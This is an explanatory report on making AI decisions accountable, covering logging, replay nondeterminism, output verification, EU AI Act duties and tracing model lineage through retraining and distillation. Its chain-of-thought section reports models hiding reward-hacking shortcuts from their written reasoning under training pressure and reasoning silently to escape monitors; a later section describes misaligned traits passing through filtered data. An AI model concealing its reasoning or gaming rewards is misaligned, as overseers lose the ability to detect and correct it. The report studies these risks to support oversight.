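Redaction keeps the text but removes sensitive details. The Traccia platform, for example, removes or replaces them before a trace leaves the system. But it is hard to know in advance which details an investigator will need. The underwriters rejected BankGPT's recommendation because it did not suit the customer's income and risk profile. A privacy filter would probably have removed those facts, leaving reviewers with the recommendation but no way to judge it.

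Redaction and hashing can undermine each other. If a log contains the words "My salary is [removed]" beside a plain hash of the original sentence, an attacker only has to guess the salary, which takes at most 200,000 attempts. A hash of the redacted sentence would avoid this, but it couldn't be used to verify the missing words. Operators who use both methods therefore need to use the secret random number or keep the hash of the original in the restricted log.

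Tiered access loses less information. BankGPT's trail already points to the full text in a restricted log, and Ojewale and colleagues would also allow redacted summaries in the main trail. Most reviewers would see only that P-8 was active and that BankGPT answered a question about mortgages. A smaller group could open the conversation once there was a complaint. *When Agents Act Unwatched* also recommends role-based access and a way to extract only the evidence needed for a dispute. These controls will slow some investigations, as Anthropic's engineers found, so an operator needs a quick procedure for exceptions. The restricted logs would also remain exposed to theft and court orders for as long as they existed.

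Only deletion removes that exposure, but it also destroys the evidence. The customer complained 110 days after her conversation. If the bank had deleted all conversations after 30 days, the reviewers could still have found the expired waiver in the main trail, but not what BankGPT told her. A bank could use its own complaint figures to keep the text for as long as complaints usually take to arrive, and longer if someone complains. It could keep the approvals and settings for years, since they contain little about customers. With any cut-off, the bank would still delete some conversations before the customer complained, most likely those of customers who take longest to discover the harm.

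## Whether a past decision can be reconstructed from its log

Suppose the bank kept the customer's whole conversation from 27 May and every setting in force that day. Its reviewers may want to know what happened, reproduce BankGPT's answer, or learn why it gave that answer. A log that is good enough for one of these goals can be useless for another.

| Goal | Question for the reviewers | What the log must hold |
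|---|---|---|
| Knowing what happened | What did BankGPT tell the customer, and which set-up produced the answer? | Exact model version, system prompt, conversation, retrieved documents, tool results, human edits and approvals, all with times |
| Reproducing the output | Does the same set-up give the same words again? | All the model's inputs in full, plus sampling settings, random seed, numerical precision, and software and hardware versions |
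| Explaining why | What in the set-up led to the bad advice? | Enough to rerun the system with one thing changed; the reasons staff gave; any reasoning the model wrote down |

For BankGPT, the system prompt is the text of its prompt template. Tool results are what other software returned during the conversation. If BankGPT called an affordability calculator, the log has to include the figure it returned, because the bank may have updated the calculator since. A replay should give the model that stored figure and the catalogue page as it stood in May.

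When a person edits an AI system's output, the log should include both the original and the edited version. If a hospital keeps only the final version of a visit summary drafted by NoteAssist, nobody can tell whether NoteAssist left out the follow-up or the doctor deleted it.

Establishing what happened is the easiest of the three goals. Reviewers can usually do it by reading the log, without running the model. Their main worry is that entries are missing or altered, and anchoring and outside receipts partly address this.

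### Why an exact replay can fail

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token *i* with the highest total,

ℓᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the token's score, *g*ᵢ is the noise and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. At a temperature of 0 the noise disappears, and the model always takes its top-scoring token. The same seed always gives the same noise. So with the weights, the inputs, the settings and the seed, a replay ought to give the same answer. It often doesn't, because the scores themselves vary slightly.

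Computers store these scores, and the numbers used to compute them, in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. For example, suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact sum is 1012.

| Server | Order of addition | Result |
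|---|---|---|
| Busy: one processor core does the whole sum | ((1000 + 4) + 4) + 4 | 1000 |
| Quiet: two cores share the sum | (1000 + 4) + (4 + 4) | 1010 |

On the busy server, 1004 rounds back to 1000 each time, so all three 4s are lost. On the quiet one, two of the 4s are added together before being added to the large number, and 1008 rounds up to 1010. Real chips keep more digits and make much smaller errors, but the effect is common. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different results.

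Server load changes the order of addition because a server handles several customers' requests together in a batch. A large batch contains enough work for each core to do whole sums alone. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine their partial results. BankGPT's customer may have asked her question at a busy time, while the reviewers replay it on an otherwise idle machine. They would have the right model, prompt and seed, but the server would add the numbers in a different order.

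Thinking Machines found that a model's answers to the same request can vary with the other requests the server is handling. Engineers often blame parallel cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were bit-for-bit identical. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would also return the same answers, but customers can't control what other customers send.

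A tiny difference in the scores changes which token the model picks only when two tokens are nearly tied. Once the model picks a different token, it continues from different text, so the answers can differ more and more. Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at a temperature of 0. The 1,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different versions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

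The most common version appeared 78 times, so a single replay would match a given original less than 8% of the time on average. This was a hard test because the answers were long and the question was open-ended. An answer of under 100 tokens might have come out the same every time. The reviewers may also not care about the exact wording, as long as the replays show whether BankGPT keeps recommending the same unsuitable mortgage. A word-for-word match matters more if the bank claims that its system didn't produce the logged answer.

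### The fix and its cost

The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the load. After Thinking Machines rewrote the three kinds of operation in which batch size can affect that order, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

In a test on a smaller model with one GPU, the standard software took 26 seconds to write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The first version of the fix took 55 seconds, and a version with one improved component took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. The fix had not been optimized much for speed, so better engineering might reduce the delay. A bank might accept answers that take 60% longer for mortgage advice, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would probably object.

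Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that the fix gives identical results only if the model, the software and the type of processor stay the same. To replay conversations years later, the bank would have to keep its old GPUs and software in working order. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parts, and Karvonen and colleagues note that in some of these models, the other requests in the batch can affect which parts a token goes through. An exact replay might then require other customers' conversations, which the bank would have good reason to withhold.

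### Checking the logged answer

The reviewers can avoid most of these difficulties if they start from the answer in the log and ask whether the stated model and settings could have produced it. Karvonen and colleagues designed DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", for this purpose. Its main version works as follows:

1. Feed the logged prompt and answer into a trusted copy of the model in a single pass. This often runs three to five times as fast as generating the answer.
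2. At each position, compute the scores, recreate the noise from the logged seed and find the token that the trusted copy would have picked.
3. Measure how far the logged token falls short of that pick: δ = (ℓ_pick + *T* × *g*_pick) − (ℓ_log + *T* × *g*_log).
4. Cap extreme values, average δ over many tokens, and compare the average with those from runs known to be correct.

The trusted copy takes the logged text as input at every position, so one early difference cannot cause later ones the way it would in a replay.

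Here is one position in an answer from BankGPT, with invented numbers and a temperature of 1:

| Candidate token | Score | Noise | Total | δ if this token is in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 5.10 | 0.40 | 5.50 | 0 |
| variable | 5.30 | 0.18 | 5.48 | 0.02 |
| offset | 2.10 | 0.30 | 2.40 | 3.10 |

The trusted copy would pick "fixed". If the log contains "variable", a small rounding error could explain it. Rounding could hardly explain "offset".

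Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each set-up. When the server was running correctly, more than 98% of its tokens matched the verifier's. They then introduced faults and counted how many tokens the method needed to separate faulty runs from correct ones almost perfectly.

| Fault | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
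| Weights compressed to 4 bits | About 300 in the best cases |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 for most models |
| Model's working memory of the conversation compressed to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand if the verifier has the same hardware and software |

Small faults take many tokens to detect because a slightly faulty server still picks the right token more than 95% of the time. Mixed hardware makes these faults even harder to detect. For the largest of the three models, the standard average could not reliably detect the change in temperature when the correct runs came from different types of GPU, but a variant that gave more weight to rare, large gaps performed well.

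Karvonen and colleagues give 5,000 to 10,000 tokens as the batch size for most purposes. If BankGPT's answers average 200 tokens, the bank would need 25 to 50 of them. It could then show that its server was running mortgage-ft-3 as stated in late May, but it could not certify the single answer that the customer received. This would still rule out a misconfigured server as the general cause of bad advice that week. The experiments dealt with faulty servers, not forged logs. A passage someone wrote into the log by hand would probably contain several tokens with very high δ, but that would need testing before anyone relied on it.

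A second version of DiFR needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. It compares short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, so the server has to save these fingerprints while it generates the original answer. The fingerprints don't show how the software chose the tokens, so a dishonest operator could write any answer, run the text through the correct model and save valid fingerprints.

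Both versions also require the model's weights. The bank has the weights for mortgage-ft-3 and could give them to an auditor it trusts, but a customer of a closed model can't get them. The provider could in principle supply a zero-knowledge proof of each answer instead, but Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that one leading system would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, after 23 days of preparation.

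### Models that change behind the same name

An operator that rents its model has to trust the provider about what is running. In the simplest case, the provider serves successive models under one name, as DeepSeek does with "deepseek-chat", and a dated version name would solve the problem. But the same weights can behave differently depending on how a company runs them, and version names don't usually specify that.

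Several companies rent out access to Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Moonshot compared how these vendors' copies called tools with how a reference copy did, and some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity. The comparison used coarse statistics, and the cause cannot be determined from it. It could be compression, a faulty setting or different software. A customer's log would have contained the name "Kimi K2" in every case.

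Providers may not know either. One fault that Anthropic described in its 2025 postmortem stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. A company in that position would have logged the correct model version in good faith. It could also have used DiFR on its own traffic, since it had the weights and the seeds.

Outsiders can make weaker checks. If a model is open, they can request answers from a vendor at a temperature of 0, which need no seed, and compare them with a trusted copy's output. This would expose an honest mistake, but a dishonest vendor could run the full model for those requests and a cheaper one for all others. Other researchers compare collections of answers statistically, which doesn't require the weights. Karvonen and colleagues note that one of these methods needs about 100 reference answers for every prompt and could not reliably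 detect compression to 8 bits.

A bank that rents a closed model could still prepare for a dispute. It could collect a large set of answers to fixed test questions on the day its committee approves the model, then repeat the questions every week. If the answers shifted clearly, reviewers would know that something had changed and roughly when, though not what. They could not make this comparison for a past date unless someone had collected answers then.

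### Written reasoning as a record of why

An exact replay would repeat the bad advice without explaining it. The earlier experiment with templates P-7 and P-8 is a better way to find the cause, and small variations between runs don't invalidate its results. But an experiment tests only the causes that somebody has thought of.

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can leave out what influenced the answer, so it is not a reliable record of why the model gave it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to questions and checking whether the model mentioned them. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, its chain of thought mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

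*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading reasoning in responses to prompts with no planted hints. In one test, models were asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, apparently because they leaned towards yes and then justified it. The rate reached 13% for one commercial model but was 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning.

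The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible because they measure different things. The 0.04% covers contradictions that anyone can see by comparing two answers. The hint experiment covers cases where the model didn't mention an influence on its answer, which someone reading only the reasoning could not detect. A bank's reviewers would be in that position.

Training can make the omissions worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the pressure against shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by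 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking while it grew. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is good evidence that training pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them. But this was one small run, and it does not show how often released models hide things.

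*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that models can now solve, without visible reasoning, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six. The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better initial training also reason better without writing anything down, and OpenAI expects written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as models improve.

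Defenders of written reasoning accept most of this. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) agree that a monitor that reads the reasoning will miss some misbehaviour, as with every other known method of oversight. They recommend using this kind of monitoring alongside other methods, and that developers consider how their decisions affect it. In 2025 OpenAI research summarised by Naru News, a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

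The defenders' other argument is that models are poor at censoring their own reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* made this case in March 2026, but the argument has since weakened. In AISI's tests, as 凤凰网 reports them, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. This suggests long reasoning will stay informative for longer than short reasoning.

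An investigator can learn more from what the model wrote in its reasoning than from what it left out. Suppose BankGPT wrote that the template required it to name a product. The reviewers would have a good lead, which they could test by deleting that requirement from the template and running the question again. If the reasoning never mentioned the template, they would still have to test the template. The reasoning belongs in the log as a source of hypotheses, if the model's supplier allows customers to store it, but an experiment has to confirm the cause.

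### What would settle the dispute

Staged incidents would show whether logs are enough to establish what happened. An operator could have a small team cause faults in a test copy of its service and keep a separate, secret record of them. Investigators with access only to the log would try to identify the model version, inputs, tool results and approvals behind each fault. The team should settle a few matters by telephone, as staff normally do, so that the trial also measures what never reaches the log.

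The dispute over reproduction is the easiest to settle because it needs only machines and time. An operator would serve real customers with the fixed order of addition, replay a random sample of answers after a week, six months and two years, and publish the share that matched and the extra cost. If nearly all matched after six months, the minimum period for keeping logs under the AI Act, regulators could reasonably require replay for high-risk systems. If new GPUs and software updates prevented matches, a check like DiFR would be more realistic to require. For rented models, the provider would have to disclose its seeds and give the weights to an auditor.

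To find out whether written reasoning helps explain a decision, researchers would need cases where they already knew the cause. They could plant a misleading line in a template, a wrong rate in a catalogue or a hint in a customer's message, and keep only the cases where rerunning the system without it changed the answer. Two groups of investigators would get the same logs and chance to run experiments, but only one group would see the reasoning. The researchers would measure how often each group found the true cause, how long it took, and how often the reasoning led people to a false one. They would have to repeat the trial with each new generation of models, since a result from a model that writes down most of its reasoning may not hold for one that doesn't.

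## Whether origins can still be traced after retraining

A hash can identify the exact weights used to answer a customer, but it can't show that two models are related. If the bank trained mortgage-ft-3 on one more batch of transcripts, one weight might move from 0.5000 to 0.5001 and the others by similar amounts. The model would give almost the same answers, but nothing in its new hash would link it to the old one.

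The maker of a retrained model can declare its parent model, though few do, or a recording program can certify the link during training. Otherwise, an investigator has to infer the link from a statistical test or from evidence found by chance.

### Composer 2 and its unnamed parent

Cursor, an American company, makes a widely used code editor with built-in AI. On 19 March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a coding model. The launch post gave prices and benchmark scores but did not mention an outside base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

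Within hours, a developer known as Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through his own server and read the requests. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that they contained the model identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is a newer open model from Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K2, and "rl" is a common abbreviation for reinforcement learning.

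Cursor's Lee Robinson soon confirmed the connection, saying that about a quarter of the compute (the total amount of calculation) behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger admitted, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog". Willison (2026) quotes a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that it had access to Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI. Cursor's later *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model and describes the training.

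Accounts of the discovery differ. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026) reports that Moonshot's head of pretraining commented publicly on similarities between the two models' tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) but later deleted the posts. A shared tokenizer is weak evidence of a shared origin, because a developer can use another company's tokenizer with entirely new weights.

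The identifier was much better evidence, but Fynn could read it only because of an oversight. Composer 1.5, the previous version, had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor quickly blocked it in Composer 2 as well. If the company had renamed the file before launch, outsiders would have had little evidence of the model's origin. Cursor never disclosed the base of the first Composer model, released in October 2025.

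The parent's identity mattered legally because Kimi K2.5's licence requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* puts Cursor's revenue at around $2 billion a year, or roughly $167 million a month. The commercial partnership may have replaced this condition, but its terms are not public.

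The known family tree looks like this:

```
Kimi K2 --> Kimi K2.5 --+--> Composer 2
                        |
                        +--> Composer 2.5
```

According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor made Composer 2.5 by going back to Kimi K2.5's weights and repeating the process it used for Composer 2, without disclosing the additional training data. The names alone would suggest that Composer 2.5 descends from Composer 2. Microsoft Azure's catalogue entry *FW Kimi K2.5* lists Kimi K2 as the parent model but gives no cut-off date for the training data.

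### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, but it does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the company as a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

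Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on this subject, but the European Commission's page dates them to 18 July 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same threshold and adds that the guidelines are not legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission still bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

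For many language models, the guidelines estimate compute as

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. Suppose BankGPT's base model has 8 billion weights and its provider trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning all the weights on 50 million tokens of transcripts would take 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which is 100,000 times too little. The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so the bank would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold.

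Composer 2 is at the other extreme. If a quarter of its compute came from Kimi K2.5, Cursor added three times the original amount, which is nine times the threshold. Under EU rules, Cursor would then be the provider of a new general-purpose model, unless Composer 2 is too specialised to count as one. Sanger told Bloomberg that Cursor had trained it only on code and that it couldn't write poems. The Commission allows exceptions for models that lack generality, but Composer 2 can also answer questions and write plans.

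A provider in this position only has to document the modification. Even that documentation would have helped here, because the AI Office's template for training summaries has a field for the models that a modified model depends on. A regulator could have demanded the base model's name, which Fynn found by accident, although the Commission had no power to impose fines when Composer 2 came out.

The modifier also needs to know the parent model's history to work out its own duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most capable, which brings stricter duties. The full text of the guidelines (European Commission, 2025) includes the compute behind any inherited weights in this total. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on about 15.5 trillion tokens and then Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion more. Since Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion of its weights for each token, this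 comes to roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If Robinson's figure covers both stages, Composer 2's total would be about 2.3 × 10²⁵. This is a rough estimate from one employee's round number, but it shows how a modified model can exceed the limit even when its parent does not.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the parent model's training compute, the guidelines instead use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for parent models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

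The rule mainly misses lightly modified models. These retain most of their parent's abilities and faults, but their makers have no duty under the guidelines to name the parent. Small changes can also add up. If five companies modify a model in turn, and each adds 30% of the compute already used to train the model it received, the total is 1.3⁵, or about 3.7 times the original. Nearly three quarters of the training compute would then have come from companies that each stayed below the threshold, assuming each compares its work with the model it received. The European Commission describes the rule as forward-looking and accepts that few modifications may currently meet the threshold.

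### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

High-risk systems have a separate test, which is whether the modification is substantial, regardless of compute. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the system's original conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The modified system counts as new and needs another assessment. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider.

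*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The human resources department then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes probably count as a substantial modification.

More routine changes are harder to classify. The department might retrain the software every year on the latest applications, or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer version. Under the Act, changes in a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider defined them in advance and assessed them. The same retraining could be substantial for one product and not for another, depending on what each provider wrote in its original documentation. Schnurr wants the Commission's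 forthcoming guidelines to include examples of changes that are substantial and changes that are not.

| | General-purpose model | High-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Added compute | Effect on compliance or purpose |
| Can a change without any training qualify? | Not under the one-third rule | Yes |
| What the new provider documents | The modification | The modified system, reusing earlier work on unaffected parts |

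A related rule applies when a new use makes a system high-risk. If another company sold BankGPT as an assistant for explaining mortgages, and the bank started using it to assess creditworthiness, the bank would become the provider of a high-risk system even if it changed none of the model's weights. Neither the purpose test nor the compute test measures whether anyone can still identify the parent model.

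### What survives further training

Thakur and Khoury's comparison of weights showed that light fine-tuning erases very little evidence of a model's origin. Meta trained Code Llama on about 500 billion more tokens, a quarter of the number used to train its parent. Code Llama scored much lower for similarity to its parent than the lightly tuned models did, but the link was still unmistakable.

Relative to its parent, Composer 2 had 12 times as much added compute as Code Llama. Nobody can tell from these results whether the test would still work, because compute is a poor guide to how far weights move. Cursor used part of the added compute for reinforcement learning, where much of the computation goes into the model's attempts at tasks. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this kind of training changed only 5–30% of the weights in the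 models it examined, even though the software was free to change all of them. Cursor also added layers that predict several tokens at once to make the model faster. It trained these layers from scratch, so they have no parent.

An outsider could not have run the comparison anyway, because Cursor does not publish Composer 2's weights. Outsiders can still test a model's answers, but such tests have mostly been tried on models that were changed much less.

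| Change to the parent | Parent's hash | Patterns in the weights | Patterns in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Lost | Mostly kept | Mostly kept |
| Light fine-tuning | Lost | Almost unchanged | Usually detectable |
| Long further training | Lost | Weaker, but clear in Code Llama | Uncertain |
| Distillation into new weights | Lost | None inherited | Some habits and mistakes may remain |

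### Distillation

In distillation, developers call the existing model the teacher and the new one the student. Where the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, training minimises

*L* = Σₓ KL(*p*_teacher(·|*x*) ‖ *p*_student(·|*x*)),

where *x* is a passage of text, *p* gives the probabilities of the next token, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Otherwise the developer simply trains the student on the teacher's written answers. Neither method copies any weights. Many different sets of weights can produce similar answers, so a student that starts from random numbers has no reason to end up with its teacher's. That is why distilled students looked like strangers in Thakur and Khoury's test.

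Most student models start from the weights of an existing model, so they have two origins, the model that supplied those weights and the model that helped produce their training data. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several small reasoning models, which it had made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples written or selected with the help of its large model R1. A comparison of weights would correctly link one of the Qwen-based students to Qwen but would miss R1, which helped produce the examples it learned to reason from. DeepSeek disclosed both origins in the models' names, so no testing was needed to identify them.

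The EU guidelines make a similar distinction. A provider must count the compute behind inherited weights towards the 10²⁵ limit, but not the compute used to train a teacher model. It must, however, count the compute used to generate private training examples, including any it discards.

A student model trained on a teacher's answers may repeat the teacher's unusual phrases or mistakes, or claim to be the teacher. But the web contains many of ChatGPT's answers, so a model can pick up such habits even if nobody distilled ChatGPT on purpose. A watermark in the teacher's answers is better evidence. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that fine-tuning on watermarked text leaves a detectable trace in the student, in favourable conditions even when only 5% of the text is watermarked. However, the teacher's developer must have added the watermark beforehand, and paraphrasing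 the answers may weaken it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model trained on another model's output can also acquire traits that no reader would find in that output. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained more than numbers and simple punctuation, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before fine-tuning.

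The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become malicious after training on insecure code, and they filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of a set of harmless questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

The effect usually disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. A short calculation helps explain why. Suppose both start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on some text change by about *J*Δ, where *J* describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes one small step towards those outputs, its weights change by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the step size (this assumes that training minimises the squared difference). The overlap between the two changes is

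Δᵀ(η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different *J* and this guarantee no longer holds.

The calculation covers a single small step, and the experiments used deliberately simple traits, so neither establishes how often this happens in commercial training. But they show that reading or filtering a dataset is not always enough to find the source of a fault. If the bank trained its next model on text written by BankGPT, it should record which version wrote the text and which base model that version came from. A datasheet that described the data only as "lists of numbers" would be accurate but would omit the important fact of which model wrote them.

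### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still distilling American models. It cited accounts linked to DeepSeek employees and said the employees had used intermediaries to hide where their requests came from.

Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It cited matching internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies as evidence. It said that some of the request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

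The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, during the peer review of its paper on R1. It denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained those models' answers. China's embassy in Washington rejected a similar accusation that the White House made in April 2026.

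The American companies' evidence comes from their own server logs, not from tests of the suspects' models. These logs can be good evidence of who sent the requests, but outsiders could not examine them, and they can't show what the recipients did with the answers. Some exchanges may have been ordinary use or benchmarking. The number of exchanges is also inconclusive, because 150,000 answers are negligible compared with the trillions of tokens in a full training run, but DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to teach its small models to reason.

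If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's answers, then Composer 2, which descends from Kimi K2.5, also partly descends from Claude. Anthropic's public evidence does not establish that Moonshot did this, and comparing the models' weights could not settle the question. Moonshot's training records could settle it if someone had the authority to demand them and a way to check that they were complete.

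### From a faulty dataset to its models

When a dataset turns out to be unlawful or faulty, investigators need to follow descent forwards, from the data to every model that learned from it. LAION-5B shows how much they would need. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for instance, learned from filtered subsets of the collection that had their own names, so a search of model cards for "LAION-5B" could miss it. To find every affected model, investigators would need records of:

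- every subset and copy made from the dataset, and the files each developer actually downloaded
- the data used in each training run, with the hash of the resulting model
- the parent of each derived model, including those made by merging or distillation
- who received each model and which products use it

A missing link prevents investigators from connecting any model below it to the dataset. If makers record each link with probability *q*, and the gaps are independent, investigators can follow a chain of *k* links with probability *q*ᵏ. They would find about 41% of the models four links from the dataset if 80% of links were recorded, and about 81% if 95% were.

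LAION withdrew the dataset after Stanford's report and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links to suspected abuse material removed. People with old copies could compare the two versions and delete the same entries. Deleting them did not change models already trained on the images. Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face, took it down the same month, but other users had copies and put the model back online.

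### Deletion orders and unlearning

Regulators can order a company to delete a model as well as the data used to develop it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition in its shops, to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in 2024 that authorities may order the erasure of a model developed with unlawfully processed personal data.

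Such an order works best when one company holds every copy. It can be applied to derived models only if someone knows where they are, and a regulator has little power over an open model on thousands of private computers. The AI Act does not solve this problem. For general-purpose models released before August 2025, the European Commission does not require retraining or unlearning if it is impossible for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be disproportionately hard. The provider must disclose and justify such cases. Poor records can therefore reduce what the provider has to do about the model.

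Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the whole model. Retraining from scratch without the data is the surest way to remove that influence, but it takes the most computing. Methods that need less computing adjust the existing weights until the model no longer gives the unwanted answers, which can leave the knowledge in place. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested models that still had about 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Compressing the weights to 4 bits raised the figure to about 83%. Such compression is an ordinary step before release, so a regulator who tested only the full-size model would have approved a fix that compression could undo.

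Unlearning also does not change models already fine-tuned from the base model. If the provider of BankGPT's base model removed the influence of some stolen medical records, mortgage-ft-3 would still contain whatever it had inherited from them. The bank would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected base model, and could do so only if it had kept its transcripts and settings. The provider would also need a list of the companies that had built on the old version.

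### Competing predictions

The four views of traceability lead to different expectations about retrained models.

| View | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Records under legal duty | Companies name their parents once regulators can fine them, and hidden bases like Composer 2's become rare |
| Records that outsiders can verify | Ordinary declarations fail when a company has a reason to hide the parent; certificates made during training do not |
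| Tests of the model | Investigators can identify parents without the maker's help, even after long retraining |
| Records alone are not enough | Even with a complete family tree, few operators withdraw models affected by faulty data |

A staged family of models would test most of this. Researchers would train several small base models, then retrain copies with 1%, 10%, 33%, 100% and 300% of the original compute, using both ordinary training and reinforcement learning. They would also distil each base model into students with related and unrelated starting weights, and mix these models with many independent ones. Developers paid a bonus for hiding the parent model would write the declarations. Separate teams of investigators would then receive the declarations, certificates made during training, the weights, or only the models' answers.

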